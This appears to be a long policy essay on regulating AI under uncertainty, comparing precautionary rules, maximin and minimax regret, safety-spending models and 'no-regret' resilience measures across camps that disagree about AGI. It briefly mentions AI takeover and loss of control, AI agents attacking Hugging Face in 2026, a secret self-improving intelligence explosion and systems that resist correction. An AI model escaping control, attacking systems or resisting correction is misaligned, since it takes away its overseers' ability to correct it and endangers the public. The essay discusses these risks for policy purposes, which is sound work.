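In "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes versions of the precautionary principle ranging from weak ones that no reasonable person could reject to strong ones that would require fundamentally rethinking regulation. His main objection to the strong versions is that they forbid every option. Suppose a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health or safety, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates possible risks of its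 own. Requiring a licence for advanced AI might delay a cure or concentrate power in a few companies, so the principle forbids the requirement. But it also forbids leaving advanced AI unlicensed, since an unlicensed system might escape human control.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking an unusual version of it. They say that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of taking precautions are seldom as great as the risks of not taking them. This is a good reply for asbestos, where using another material cost little compared with the harm from lung disease. It is less helpful for AI, because people fear catastrophe either way. Some think that unrestricted development could end in an AI takeover, and others think that heavy restrictions could leave a few firms with dangerous power.

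In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies is not enough, because the evidence that a precaution would cause harm may also reach that level. His solution is proportionality, which has two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle a government uses to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that the government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. He gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as the kind of action that consistency might exclude. A government cannot justify a war as a precaution if the same standard of evidence shows that the war itself might be disastrous.

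Steel's reply answers Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle, but it doesn't make any particular AI policy unavoidable. Suppose a legislature justifies licences with the version "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could lead to catastrophe, restrict it". If there is equally good evidence that licences could lead to catastrophe, for example by driving research to less careful countries, this version cannot support them. The legislature would have to find a different precaution or a version that demands better evidence, and either way it would need to know what licences would do.

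The weak principle is easier to defend, though Sunstein complains that everyone already follows it. Steel disagrees, because the principle rules out any decision method that uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost-benefit analysis that needs precise probabilities. An official who refused to consider any protection against loss of control until forecasters agreed on a number would break even this weak rule. But she could follow it without restricting anyone, by funding research or preparing for emergencies. In this modest sense a precautionary policy is very hard to avoid, and few people in the normal technology camp would want to.

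### Planning for the worst case

Tokson defends a more demanding approach, arguing that when a new technology has uncertain costs and benefits and a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulators can follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks AI fits this description and concludes that meaningful regulation now is better than waiting for more precise estimates.

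He developed the argument with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin in *Systemic Regulation of AI* (Arbel, 2024). They do not think an AI catastrophe is likely, and they propose that government should approve new systems, not ban AI research. They also have four replies to people who say that caution would cost society AI's benefits:

- Many of the benefits bring harms with them, as when AI raises output by replacing workers.
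- Human life is already so valuable, and people so inventive without superhuman AI, that avoiding extinction may justify giving up enormous gains.
- Officials could relax the rules if an asteroid or a lethal pandemic made powerful AI necessary.
- People have a moral duty to err on the side of caution, especially as later generations can still choose to speed up.

The last reply is the most persuasive, because people can build AI later but cannot reverse extinction. But building it later would not help those who die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. The third reply is weaker, since a society that had held AI back for years might be unable to build what it needed in time. Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and answer that it cannot justify having no regulation. That is true, but it does not settle how much regulation to have.

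Maximin also makes it hard to justify stopping at licences. The rule compares policies only by their worst outcomes, so if a complete ban on advanced AI has the least bad worst outcome, maximin requires the ban, however great its drawbacks and however unlikely the danger.

For this reason, philosophers who defend maximin usually limit it to special circumstances. Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb that does not generally apply. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle from Rawls's conditions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin is appropriate when:

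1. nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes;
2. the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. With option A you will either get $100 or be shot, and with option B you will get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

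AGI clearly meets the third condition, since human extinction is unacceptable by any standard, and it comes close to meeting the first. Sunstein asks how anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks complete ignorance is rare, because officials can often at least say that a probability lies within some range.

The fourth condition is in dispute. According to Hopster, scholars of precaution all seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of an AI takeover with an alien invasion was easier to defend before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. But officials who use maximin still have to think about probability, because they must judge whether a catastrophe is realistic. Tokson relies on a survey in which a majority of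 AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent, although the rule he recommends does not use the figure.

Of the four conditions, AGI fits the second worst. The autonomous power camp and the normal technology camp both expect large benefits from AI. Only the mirage camp thinks society would lose little by holding AI back, and it is also the least likely to consider the catastrophe realistic. So no camp can easily accept all four conditions.

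A defender could instead follow the economist Jonathan Aldred, who takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction may well be one of these. But this interpretation works only if the cautious option guarantees that people avoid extinction, and no proposed licence for AI can guarantee that.

Gardiner's principle has another drawback, which Sunstein and Steel both discuss. If a precaution is cheap and certain to prevent a catastrophe, people will take it without a special principle. Steel adds that many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so they don't show which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive or might fail. AI policy consists largely of these harder cases.

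### What caution could cost

Winter and Bullock consider a simpler argument for precaution. If extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit, so a government should always act to reduce that chance. They accept the argument in theory but think it proves little about AI. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its risks are not obviously "more infinite" than its benefits. They add that a richer society might be more willing and able to protect itself from disasters, and that if democracies restricted AI, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, so the overall danger might not fall.

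This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the possible loss settles the matter. If restricting AI and not restricting it could both lead to catastrophe, a government has to ask whether a policy raises or lowers the total chance of one. But Winter and Bullock don't estimate those chances. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely than war or disease to end humanity can accept their reasoning and still favour strict controls.

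They prefer to replace precaution with the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run. They admit that this rule is almost as rough. The autonomous power camp would also say that it assumes AI is like earlier technologies, none of which could pursue goals of its own. And the historical record could not include a technology that caused human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

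Mistaken caution can also kill people. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear energy has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other power sources. Earlier writers used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for maximin, and Sunstein notes that these examples now look badly out of date. Those writers considered the worst the technologies could do but paid too little attention to what society would lose without them.

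The economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. He imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value fairly slowly (log utility), people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, as many economists assume, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who are already well off gain more from extra years of life than from further consumption.

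If AI also improved health enough to halve death rates, even quite cautious people should accept an extinction risk of about 25%, because a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI. That result depends on counting only the people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so anyone who cares about them should accept much less risk. Still, the calculation shows why Gardiner's second condition matters so much. A government can reasonably care little about cheaper consumer goods, but it would have a hard time justifying the same attitude to cures.

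### A worked example

An example shows how much the choice of policy depends on the decision rule and how much on the facts. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. In the gradual world, AI spreads slowly and stays under control. In the dangerous world, AGI arrives soon and is hard to control. The government can leave developers mostly alone (light touch), build up its own expertise and ability to respond (capacity building), or require a licence to develop advanced AI (strict licensing).

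| Policy | Gradual world | Dangerous world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 100 | −1,000 | 800 |
| Capacity building | 95 | −600 | 400 |
| Strict licensing | 60 | −200 | 40 |

A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy would have done in the same world. Licensing has a regret of 40 in the gradual world, where light touch is the best policy, and none in the dangerous world.

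If the chance of the dangerous world is *p*, the three policies have expected values of 100 − 1,100*p* for light touch, 95 − 695*p* for capacity building and 60 − 260*p* for licensing. Light touch is best when *p* is below 1.2%, capacity building when it is between 1.2% and 8.0%, and licensing when it is above 8.0%. If the government could choose only between light touch and licensing, the threshold for licensing would be 4.8%, as in the earlier formula for evidence thresholds. Adding an option that gives some of the protection, with a smaller loss if the world is not dangerous, makes licensing harder to justify.

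A government that follows maximin can choose licensing without knowing *p*, because licensing's worst outcome, −200, is the least bad of the three. Minimax regret, which selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, also leads to licensing, whose maximum regret is 40, compared with 400 and 800 for the other policies. This looks like a strong argument for precaution, because two different rules agree and neither requires a forecast.

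The rules still differ in how they treat lost benefits. Suppose the government could also ban advanced AI, with a result of −20 in the gradual world and −100 in the dangerous one. It would have to impose the ban under maximin but would keep to licensing under minimax regret, because the largest regret from licensing would now be 100, compared with 120 for the ban. Some scholars regard minimax regret as the better form of precaution because it gives weight to forgone benefits. Others think precaution means avoiding the worst case, and prefer maximin.

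Now leave the ban aside and suppose that licensing backfires, perhaps because it drives development abroad or leaves society dependent on a few companies whose systems then fail. In the dangerous world, licensing then yields −700 instead of −200, which is better than light touch but worse than capacity building. Maximin now favours capacity building, whose worst outcome is −600. So does minimax regret, because the largest regret is 5 for capacity building, 100 for licensing and 400 for light touch.

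No probability of the dangerous world could now justify licensing, because capacity building does better in both worlds. Someone certain that dangerous AGI would arrive next year should reject the licence, and so should someone who expected none for a century. They would still disagree about whether to build capacity. With the original numbers, however, a person who gave the dangerous world a 20% chance and one who gave it 0.12% (the final estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk) would want opposite policies.

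A government will rarely know in advance whether a licence would work. If it thinks success and failure are equally likely in the dangerous world, licensing has an expected result of −450 there and becomes the best choice only when *p* is above 18.9%, compared with 8.0% before. The two cautious rules also now disagree. Under maximin, the government chooses capacity building, because licensing could result in −700. Under minimax regret, it chooses licensing, because licensing falls at most 100 short of the best alternative, whereas capacity building falls 400 short if licences would have worked.

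Disagreement about what policies do can therefore matter more than disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Research into whether licences drive developers abroad, or whether inspectors can detect violations, might do more to settle the policy question than another survey of AGI timelines. Timelines would still matter, because if researchers found that licences work well, the choice would again depend on whether the chance of the dangerous world was above or below 8%.

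### Does it help to weight the camps equally?

The drawback of giving each camp's forecast the same weight is that the result depends on how officials count the camps. A government might still try this as a way to be neutral, because no camp could complain that officials had favoured another.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the mirage camp puts the probability of the dangerous world at 0%, the normal technology camp at 1% and the autonomous power camp at 20%. The average is 7%, so with the original payoffs the government should build capacity. Averaging only the normal technology and autonomous power camps, on which the Federation of American Scientists concentrates, gives 10.5%, so the government should require licences. The policy changes only because the mirage camp is left out.

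Dividing a camp has a similar effect. If officials separate people who expect AI to spread over decades from those who expect somewhat faster change, and both groups give the dangerous world a 1% probability, the average of the four camps is 5.5%. If they instead divide the autonomous power camp into three, as Williams does, and each part assigns it 20%, the average of the five camps is 12.2%. The Federation says its camps are "not rigid groups" and that many people hold views from more than one, so there is no natural number of camps to use.

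The same problem arises if a government ignores the camps and treats every possible future as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers the principle essentially arbitrary, because officials who have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another also have no reason to think them equally likely. In the two-world example, the principle would give the dangerous world a 50% chance, but only a 20% chance if officials divided the gradual world into four versions by how fast the economy grew.

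Officials could weight the camps by size instead, but the answer would depend on whom they surveyed. They could use track records, but so far these favour neither side's view of long-term risk. Every set of weights is a judgment about whose reasoning deserves more trust. Officials should make that judgment openly rather than hide it in a decision about who counts as a separate camp.

Officials may not always need an exact weight. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when people know only the range an answer falls in. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without arguing about the exact figure. In the example, an official confident that *p* lies between 2% and 7% could choose capacity building on the same basis. But a range from 0.12% to 20% includes probabilities at which each of the three policies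 is best. If officials take both groups of forecasters seriously, they must decide how much to trust each.

### How much should governments spend on safety?

Jones has also studied an easier question than whether to restrict AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it less likely to kill everyone. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown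 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and measures that reduce a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending more leaves less to enjoy now but makes it likelier that the person will be alive later. If *s* is the best share of income to spend, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones regards 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ* as low values. With these values and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which suggests spending nearly 2% of income.

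The full model allows for the fact that each additional dollar achieves less than the last. Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People care only about themselves and give no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

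| Assumption | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People give some weight to future generations | 29.5 |

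The best amount to spend each year depends less on when the danger arrives than on how much of the risk spending can remove. Moving the danger from five years away to 20 reduces the best annual spending by about two fifths, partly because society would have more years in which to spend. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, instead of half, the best amount would be zero.

Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, or almost $7,000 for each American. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the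 share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

These results strengthen the case for spending much more on AI safety, because they do not depend on concern for distant generations or on a high probability of doom. But they still depend on the size of the risk, which the camps dispute. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the model is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24%, as it is on the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12%. Jones drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so only a small share of the runs used estimates that low.

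The values for effectiveness are even less certain, since nobody has tried spending several per cent of GDP on AI safety and there may not be enough useful work to absorb the money. According to Gilson (2026), Jones himself says he can't say exactly what the right number is. A spending programme would be easier to justify to sceptics than a licence, because it would not forbid anyone to build anything. But the model cannot show whether the government should also require licences, because it takes the development of AI as given and leaves out the benefits and drawbacks of a slower pace.

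## Which policies make sense whichever camp is right, and are they enough?

People who disagree about AGI can often support the same law for different reasons, as they might with a duty to report AI incidents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", because people agree on what to do without having to agree on why.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. The field then seemed divided between people worried about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more advanced AI. Stix and Maas think such agreements are useful when the disagreement is intractable and the parties share an urgent practical problem. A disagreement can be intractable because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because there is no time to argue it through. The AGI dispute meets the first condition, since eight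 weeks of structured argument barely moved either side in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The problem's urgency depends partly on timelines, but the 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives even people with long timelines a reason to act.

Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what these agreements can achieve. Nanotechnology, by contrast, suffered from division. A public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas believe it lost a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

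This is advice for experts who want influence. Ministers' interests differ, because if they hear only the shared conclusions, they may not learn how much the experts disagree about everything else.

A law based on such an agreement comes close to neutrality of reasons, and it would still have support if one camp turned out to be wrong. But the disputed reasons matter again when someone has to settle the details, such as when a legislature defines what counts as an incident.

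### What both sides accepted in 2025

In July 2025 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop attended by Kapoor, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought in Narayanan and two more *AI 2027* authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. He wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

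The result was Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. At least one of its forecasts already looks out of date, but its policy proposals depend much less on particular dates. All six authors accept that:

- the law should require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, and developers should publish detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe;
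- independent auditors should evaluate models during training as well as at the end;
- whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need stronger legal protection;
- governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry, test models that affect national security and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place alone;
- current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making;
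- governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself without outsiders knowing.

They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", so readers might not expect them to concede this much.

*AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and quickly gains new abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow this down. But they accept that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They can therefore support the same monitoring as those who expect an explosion, though they expect it to find much less.

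Both camps support a ban on AI control of critical systems, but they disagree about the future. *AI 2027* holds that people might one day sensibly hand important decisions to AI, after rigorous proof that it is safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. The camps also disagree about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards will help manage AI even if alignment fails, but *AI 2027* expects those safeguards to break down as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

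Most importantly, the agreement is about how to prepare before the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The authors have not agreed on whether strong AGI is coming. They all say that AI will be a normal technology until roughly that point, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

The essay is still good evidence that a shared programme is possible, because the people who wrote it had publicly defended two of the most sharply opposed views in the debate. But there were only six of them, all were willing to write together, and none was from the mirage camp. Agreement has also not been enough to get the policies adopted. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on transparency, auditing and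 legal protection for safety researchers.

### Four groups of resilience policy

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already proposed a larger programme for resilience, with policies sorted into four groups.

| Group | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Whatever happens with AI |
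| Building the capacity for defence and policymaking | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Whatever happens with AI |
| Direct protection | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, help for defenders who want to use AI | Whatever happens with AI |
| Spreading AI and power over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | If AI stays normal; it might make a superintelligence harder to control |

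They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope people with very different beliefs about AI can support them. In their 2026 essay, they give more practical examples. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, which often cannot afford good defences. They could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

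Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of computer worms encouraging. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and software makers responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Nobody had to restrict access to computers. The transition was painful, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and for a time teenagers could take down leading websites. This history is a good precedent only for attacks that society can survive and learn from.

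Resilience also appeals to people whose main concern is international competition. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reaches advanced AI second but handles accidents better could end up ahead. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. His argument concerns the many possible futures between abundance and extinction, so it has little bearing on the disaster that most worries the autonomous power camp.

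Even the no-regret groups may contain conflicts. Helping defenders use AI seems harmless if a power company's engineers use it to find flaws and then make the repairs themselves. But if attacks become too fast for people to handle, the company may want AI to change the grid's software without waiting for approval. That could amount to autonomous control of a critical system, which the joint essay rules out.

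### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock build a complete strategy, which they call radical optionality, out of preparation. A government following it would avoid heavy regulation for now, while doing everything it could to become capable of regulating well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
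2. Its abilities, risks and benefits are profoundly uncertain, and so is the best way to manage them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Much of the programme is about information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive material, such as internal test results, privately to a federal agency. Winter and Bullock say that an American reporting rule proposed under President Biden would in effect have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. Whistleblower protection would cover reports of serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic's Claude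 Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

Governments would also test models themselves and set voluntary security standards, which they could make a condition of public contracts. They would hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of specialists in private companies to call on in an emergency.

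Legislators would leave technical definitions to an agency that could update them, because definitions fixed in law can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics as well as against a dangerous AI system.

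The strategy is radical because they want governments to commit "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to it. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, the remaining 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. That is true only if the benefit is large enough. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working has to be worth more than $20 billion when it works. Some programmes would easily meet that standard, but a badly designed one would not, however important AI turned out to be. Skilled staff and political goodwill are also scarce, so an agency that tried everything would probably do some of it badly.

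Readers could object that the first assumption already takes a side. Winter and Bullock say that defending it is beyond the scope of their essay. In a shorter version for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) does not try to persuade readers who are certain that AGI is hype, and asks others to accept only that transformative AI is possible within about 15 years.

This assumption does take a side, but most informed people share it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists, who are hardly alarmists, gave answers that imply a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's eventual effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, so they dispute the speed more than the scale. The assumption mainly excludes the mirage camp, whose members could still support audits and whistleblower protection as defences against fraud, though they would have no reason to support almost unlimited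 spending. Governments can therefore justify the individual measures without taking a side, but not the size of the programme.

The advice to avoid heavy regulation for now is more controversial, because it favours people who think there is still time. Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of stricter rules should back the pair's proposals anyway, since these would improve on the status quo and are more likely to become law. This is sensible advice for campaigners, but it means the two sides agree only on building capacity. One reader of Bullock's article remarked that deciding when to use that capacity is the harder problem. Another argued that an expert staff would be hard to build after the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence in June 2026.

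### Policies that are robust to dates but not to danger

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar list by asking how much each policy depends on timelines. They recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from a completely different technical approach. Other policies do depend on timelines. For example, strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI may come soon, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense only if it will take longer.

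Some economic policies could adjust to the evidence, with retraining and unemployment support expanding as people lose work. But legislators would have to create the schemes years in advance. And if AI replaced many kinds of office workers at once, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain them for.

Sarma and colleagues also say that support for domestic AI research and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of timelines. In issue 405 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) similarly counts investment in chip factories and electricity generation among "no regret" actions.

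These policies may make sense whenever AGI arrives, but people who disagree about its danger will still disagree about them. Someone who expects people to lose control of AGI would regret public spending that made it arrive sooner, whether it came in 2030 or 2040. Sarma and colleagues also want government to keep America's competitive advantage, an aim other countries have no reason to share. Officials who call a policy no-regret therefore need to say which disagreement it is meant to withstand.

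### Policies that help in one future and harm in another

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise, the usual political instinct, is "unlikely to work" for the policies on which the camps disagree, and they call the tension between those policies "inescapable". To defend against a superintelligence, governments would want a small number of developers under central control. They would want to prevent that concentration, and spread the technology, if the threat were people who misuse ordinary AI or use it to gain power over others.

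| Policy | If AI stays a normal technology | If AGI comes soon and is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download | More competition, and more people able to study models and build defences | Nobody can take back a dangerous model |
| Requiring licences for advanced AI | A few firms dominate, and a flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it | Government has fewer developers to supervise |
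| Restricting exports of advanced chips | Rival countries have time to build their own chip industries | Rivals have less computing power in the years that matter most |

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate dependence on one product with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran it that worms could exploit the same flaws everywhere. They add that if only a few companies could build advanced models, only those companies' employees would have the access needed for much safety research.

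The value of a policy such as export controls can depend solely on when transformative AI arrives. In his essay on broad timelines for Forethought, Ord suggests that by 2035 the American controls may well have backfired by giving China a reason to develop its own chips and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. He also mentions that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2028 instead, China will have had much less time to catch up. However, China might have built up its chip industry even without the controls.

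Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) instead lists export controls among the measures that keep options open. They may stop doing so after some years, once a rival can make what it used to buy. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the controls can keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long.

Governments can review such policies as they learn more, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to be ready to change course on open models. But reversing a policy doesn't always undo its effects. A legislature can lift an export control, but the factories a rival built in response will remain. If a legislature encourages companies to release open models and later changes its mind, it can affect only future releases.

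### Are the no-regret measures enough?

Clark, who works in the industry, discussed this problem in his newsletter in March 2025. He believed that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he worried about recommending policies that would make sense only if he was right. So he had recommended only measures that would help on any timeline. Besides policies on chips and electricity, these were independent testing of AI, better monitoring of the economy, and stronger security at the leading companies.

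Then he asked whether this would be sufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!" He described three stronger actions that governments or companies might regret if the short timelines were wrong:

- Extreme security at AI companies would make theft harder, but it would also make the staff miserable and slow their work. Companies might later abandon it and end up less secure.
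- Compulsory testing by outsiders before release would add delay and could provoke a political backlash, as SB 1047 had.
- Dramatic public warnings about particular misuses might persuade politicians, but if the danger did not appear, people would be less likely to believe the next warning. A warning might also give criminals ideas.

Clark did not recommend these actions. He said that the questions had no obvious answers and called for a wider discussion.

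Security and testing appear on both of his lists. He counts moderate security and a healthy market in independent tests as no-regret measures, but not extreme security or compulsory tests. Whether a policy is no-regret depends partly on how far a government takes it, so people who agree on "more testing" may still disagree about whether to make it compulsory.

Fifteen months later Amodei, who runs the company Clark co-founded, wrote that policies meant to keep options open "are not enough". He defended the earlier focus on transparency, arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and that detailed rules might have missed the most serious ones. But he thought Mythos Preview had removed the doubt about cybersecurity risks, and that biological risks might soon follow.

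Amodei now wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. He would not go further yet, though he thinks stricter measures may become necessary fairly soon.

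His company would have to pass these tests, which gives his proposal some credibility, though the company might cope with them more easily than a smaller competitor would. His account fits the view that governments should gather evidence first and regulate once they understand the problem. But he also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology, which is the delay Clark asked about.

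In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball gave a reason to stop at modest measures even if AGI is near, though he was not responding to Clark. He said some actions are good in any future, while many others depend on details nobody knows yet. His example was AI that can learn new skills while people use it. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a very large working memory, and the rules would then need little change. Or they might build a model that permanently changes itself as it learns, which would bring very different risks. Ball did not want to regulate on the assumption that either would happen.

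He makes an exception for threats that people already understand well. Mathematicians have good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so it made sense for the American government to set standards for new encryption before such computers existed. He thinks parts of cybersecurity and biosecurity are similar. According to a summary by Wiblin, Ball also favours measures that address present harms, since some of the technical fixes that make chatbots safer for suicidal teenagers would also help to prevent the misuse of AI for biological weapons. (Ball has since left his think tank to build a policy team at OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.)

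Ball's example is a strong argument against writing technical details into law. It counts less against a general power to test models and block dangerous ones, because a regulator would not have to predict how models learn. It does expose a weakness in Amodei's scheme, though, because a model that keeps changing could pass a single check before release and become dangerous afterwards.

Kapoor and Narayanan would have governments respond to Clark's worry by investing much more in resilience. If restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities by only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare society for those abilities before they spread. Governments that don't do this may later need measures that are "more onerous and less effective".

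They are also frank about why it has not happened. Resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local authorities to improve their defences. The American government is not good at this kind of work, and an executive order aimed at a few AI companies is much easier. Their answer is therefore least convincing under the assumption that worried Clark, that powerful AI is two years away, because the policy they prefer may take longer than that.

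It also mainly addresses misuse. Securing a hospital's computers protects it better against any attacker, human or AI, but does not help a developer correct a system that resists correction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that many defences against misaligned AI would also lie outside the model, in ordinary safeguards such as financial controls. They and *AI 2027* disagree about whether these safeguards would hold against AI far more capable than people.

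Several supporters of preparation accept that it might not be enough. Sarma and colleagues say that many of their recommendations may not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. They advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. Winter and Bullock concede that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing.

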